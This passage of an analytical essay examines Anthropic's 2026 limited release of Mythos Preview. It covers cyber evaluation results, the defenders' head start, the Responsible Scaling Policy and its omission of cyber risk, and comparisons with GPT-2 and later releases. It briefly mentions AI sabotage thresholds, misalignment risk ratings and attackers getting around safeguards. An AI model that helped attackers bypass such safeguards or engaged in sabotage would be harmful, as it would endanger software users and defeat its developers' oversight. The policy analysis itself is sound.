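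By May GPT-5.5 had finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which matched Mythos Preview's original score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the model) succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 3 successes from 6 with any confidence, so the results are consistent with anything from a tie to a clear Anthropic lead.

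The simulated attack also leaves out much of what worried Anthropic. It takes place on a small network with no active defences, and the attacker already has access at the start. It doesn't measure how well a model finds zero-days in well-tested software and writes exploits for them. In the academic benchmarks of exploit writing published in May, Mythos Preview was still well ahead of the other models tested under the same conditions. OpenAI had caught up on one important measure in 16 days, but that doesn't show that it had caught up overall.

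Counting from 7 April also understates how long the partners had the model, because many had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic's own staff first got an early version on 24 February, 58 days before GPT-5.5 came out, so the earliest partners probably had the model for between 16 and 58 days before that release.

Both figures are short compared with the time it takes to fix software. Anthropic allows 135 days before it publishes a flaw's details. Sixteen days is less than an eighth of that, and the 63 days before Anthropic's own general release of a Mythos-class model is less than half. If the head start ended when the next comparable model went on sale, defenders had time to find many flaws but not to fix most of them.

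Neither interval shows when attackers got such a model, though. Fable 5, released on day 63, routes security requests to Opus 4.8, so the public got Mythos-class programming ability without Mythos-class hacking ability. GPT-5.5 is harder to judge because AISI's scores measure what it could do in a test, not what a criminal could get from the public product with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The head start would end only when attackers had a comparable model with weak safeguards, or a reliable way around strong ones.

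Anthropic seems to have had that later point in mind. On 2 June, after the GPT-5.5 results were public, it wrote that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027. This is only a forecast, from a company with an interest in its own lead, but it is a better guide to the danger than the date of a rival's launch.

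The limited release kept Anthropic from ending defenders' head start itself on 7 April, but how long the head start lasted depended on how fast other developers moved. AISI had estimated in February that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. At that pace, defenders could not expect a lead of much more than a few months.

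### Cost, capacity and publicity

Anthropic may have had other reasons for holding the model back, such as cost. The best evidence is the leaked March draft, which mentioned high running costs. Prices also suggest that the model was expensive to run. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.7, and it priced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 40% of the Mythos Preview rate. By June, then, it could sell a model at least as good for much less.

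Anthropic's computing capacity was also tight. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers for usage until it had enough capacity to include the model again. Releasing Mythos Preview to every subscriber in April would presumably have strained capacity even more.

This evidence is indirect, because a price isn't the same as a cost and a shortage in June doesn't prove there was one in April. Cost and capacity are a good explanation for keeping Mythos Preview out of ordinary subscriptions, but they don't explain why partners could use it only for security, or why other businesses couldn't buy it through the API. Anthropic could have charged those businesses the same high price it set for partners, which would have limited demand. Instead it promised the partners free usage credits, an odd choice for a company acting only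 to save computing power.

There is even less evidence that Anthropic withheld the model for publicity. Announcing a model so capable that few were allowed to use it brought Anthropic attention, and the lobbying for access shows that the restriction made the model more sought after. But these benefits don't prove that Anthropic restricted the model to get them, and it also gave up two months of general sales of its best model. In June teiss noted that wider access might help the company, then valued at $965 billion, keep its momentum as it raced OpenAI to go public. That commercial reason to release a Mythos-class model would also have applied in April.

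## How the decision compares with Anthropic's earlier releases and with GPT-2

Anthropic had held a model back before. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic chose not to release it because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues worried that it would set off an arms race between developers. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the same month, compared AI's possible impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and said the company wasn't confident that things would go well.

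The 2022 decision is only a loose precedent for the one in April 2026. In 2022 Amodei worried about how rival developers would react to a release, while in 2026 Anthropic worried mainly about what users would do with the model.

Between those two decisions, Anthropic usually responded to greater risk by adding protections and releasing the model. It introduced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The early versions defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, notes an exception to this commitment from the second version on, which let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass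 the same threshold without equivalent ones.

For example, when Anthropic made Claude Opus 4 generally available in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

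Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, also on general release. Anthropic determined that the model was below one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but wrote that ruling out that ability with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and kept Opus 4.6 on sale.

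Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. Most readers could not check the card's description by trying the model, as they ordinarily can.

Vetting partners was less new. In October 2024, Anthropic had described plans for a tiered system that would give the public standard safeguards and could give vetted partners looser ones. In April 2026, it gave vetted partners access with looser safeguards but did not release the model to the public.

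### What the Responsible Scaling Policy had to do with it

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave staff access to the first early version of Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops to improve safety while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports on its models, and it turned its most demanding measures into industry-wide recommendations.

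The new policy has thresholds for four kinds of capability:

- helping people make known types of chemical or biological weapons
- helping them make new and far more destructive types
- sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets
- automating research and development in key fields, including AI

None of these covers cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, although Anthropic had listed them as a capability under "active assessment". Version 3.0 removed the references to them without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

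Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision on general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Some readers took this as an admission that the policy had failed to restrain a dangerous model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that open access would have given attackers exploits for nearly all important software, and finds it alarming that the new policy did not identify the danger. Anthropic already knew about Mythos Preview when it issued the policy. Thezvi is somewhat reassured that the company held the model back anyway, but this leaves the public relying more on Anthropic's judgement than on its rules.

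A more charitable reading is that Anthropic judged cyber risk separately. The RSP deals with catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage policy and other work. Cyberattacks could do great damage without reaching that level. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had also clarified in version 3.1 of the RSP that it could pause development or take similar measures even when the policy did not require them.

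The charitable reading better describes what happened, since a policy with no cyber threshold could not have required Anthropic to withhold a model for its hacking skills. But the criticism still holds, because Anthropic decided what the policy would cover. The company also uses a lower threshold for catastrophe for regulatory purposes, counting risks of more than 50 deaths in one incident, or of $1 billion in damage. A serious cyberattack could cause that much damage without destabilising the world.

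Because the RSP left out cyber risk, it also gave outsiders no test for when a Mythos-class model would be safe to release to everyone. Anthropic revised the policy several times after April, but the July 2026 version still requires extra risk analyses between regular reports only for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research.

### The complaint about a late risk analysis

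Version 3.0 did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of a new model's risks if it deployed the model publicly and the model was significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. It also required a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic's (2026) analysis of Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, 42 days after staff first got the model. By then, some partners had been using it for several weeks.

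The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. In the system card, Anthropic seems to treat the April release to partners as one that triggers the rule. According to the post, there is no apparent principled reason to count that release but ignore the earlier one to launch partners.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means the general public can use the model, which it never could. On that reading Anthropic broke no rule, but the policy oddly covers internal use and general availability without covering the limited release that Anthropic chose.

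The post is more tentative about the 30-day rule. The policy set no deadline for determining whether an internal model posed significant extra risk, so Anthropic could argue that the 30 days had not run out, or had never started. Anthropic later rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the policy doesn't define how much higher the risk must be to count as significant.

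Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. On 26 May it revised its rules for these analyses without mentioning the complaint in its summary of the changes. Under the July version, the 30 days still run from Anthropic's own determination.

The post treats the matter as minor, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The matter also has little to do with why Anthropic withheld the model, because the disputed analysis dealt with misalignment and the decision was largely about hacking.

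### How OpenAI released GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, such as fake news, and at first released only a small version with 124 million parameters (weights), compared with about 1.5 billion in the full version. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some AI researchers considered this a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

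OpenAI moved to a staged release in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters, and it released a version with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it gave four universities and research institutes access to the full model so they could study its risks. OpenAI said in August that their findings would influence whether it released the full model, and that evidence of misuse could change its plans.

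Researchers at Cornell University tested how believable GPT-2's text was. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% overstates how convincing the model was without help.

Detecting the text was also difficult. OpenAI put the accuracy of automatic detectors in the low to mid 90s, and thought that a practical system would need 99.9% or more. The difference matters because most text is written by people. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written articles, while one with an error rate of 0.1% would flag 1,000. Detectors did even worse when someone had fine-tuned the model by training it further on a particular kind of text.

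Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for particular extremist ideologies. This showed that misuse was possible, but when OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then the restriction was also becoming less effective. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, said at the time that the staged release wasn't very useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

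Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI during this period. Jack Clark was its policy director and handled much of the communication about GPT-2. In June 2019 he told the US Congress that the staged release was a prototype for responsible publication. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and his sister Daniela also worked at OpenAI. Given this history, they probably had GPT-2 in mind in April 2026, but that isn't evidence that it shaped the decision.

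### The two cases compared

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer withheld | The weights of the larger versions | Hosted access for ordinary customers |
| Harm feared | Mass-produced deceptive text | Cyberattacks |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of the model's writing | Working exploits and patched flaws, plus many claims that outsiders couldn't check |
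| Who got access | Anyone, for the smaller versions; four research partners, for the full model | More than fifty organisations, for defensive security |
| What ended the restriction | Full release after about nine months | Nothing, for this model; a Mythos-class model with cyber safeguards went on general release after 63 days |

With GPT-2, OpenAI was deciding whether to publish weights, which it could never take back, so it had good reason to go slowly even on thin evidence. Anthropic could have offered hosted access and withdrawn it if things went wrong, so refusing even that was a stricter step. But withdrawing access doesn't undo all the harm, because an attacker who already has a working exploit can keep using it.

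Anthropic also had better evidence of danger when it announced its decision than OpenAI had with GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found flaws, some of which developers had already patched. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write fluently, but the Cornell results on whether readers believed its text came later. thezvi describes the GPT-2 delay as a general precaution that was reasonable at the time, even though the model turned out to be harmless.

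A delay can also remove some of the danger from Mythos Preview permanently, because software developers can fix a flaw once they know about it, and even a short head start helps. Researchers used the months before GPT-2's full release to study detection, but no similar fix could protect readers from persuasive fake text. This difference is the strongest reason not to treat GPT-2's harmless outcome as evidence that Anthropic was too cautious.

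### Voice Engine and GPT-6 Astra

thezvi calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer did not at first release for public use at all. Taken literally, that is wrong, since Anthropic itself had held back the first Claude in 2022. OpenAI's Voice Engine is another counterexample. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that this model could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but let only a small group of partners use it for that. It was worried about impersonation, especially in an election year.

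Voice Engine is an imperfect match because OpenAI was already using it to produce ChatGPT's preset voices, although the public could not use it to clone a voice. It was also a specialised speech model, unlike Mythos Preview. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Mythos Preview was the first general-purpose language model since GPT-2 that a leading developer announced but closed to ordinary customers because of its potential for misuse. GPT-3 is close to being an exception, since OpenAI made customers apply for access at its launch in 2020.

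OpenAI later faced a similar decision about hacking skills. On 1 September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

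Two days later OpenAI began rolling out Astra to selected organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI restricted one capability and sold the rest of the model, much as Anthropic had done in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But OpenAI's written policy had a threshold for cyber risk, and the company announced that Astra had crossed it. Anthropic's RSP had no such threshold when the company withheld Mythos Preview.
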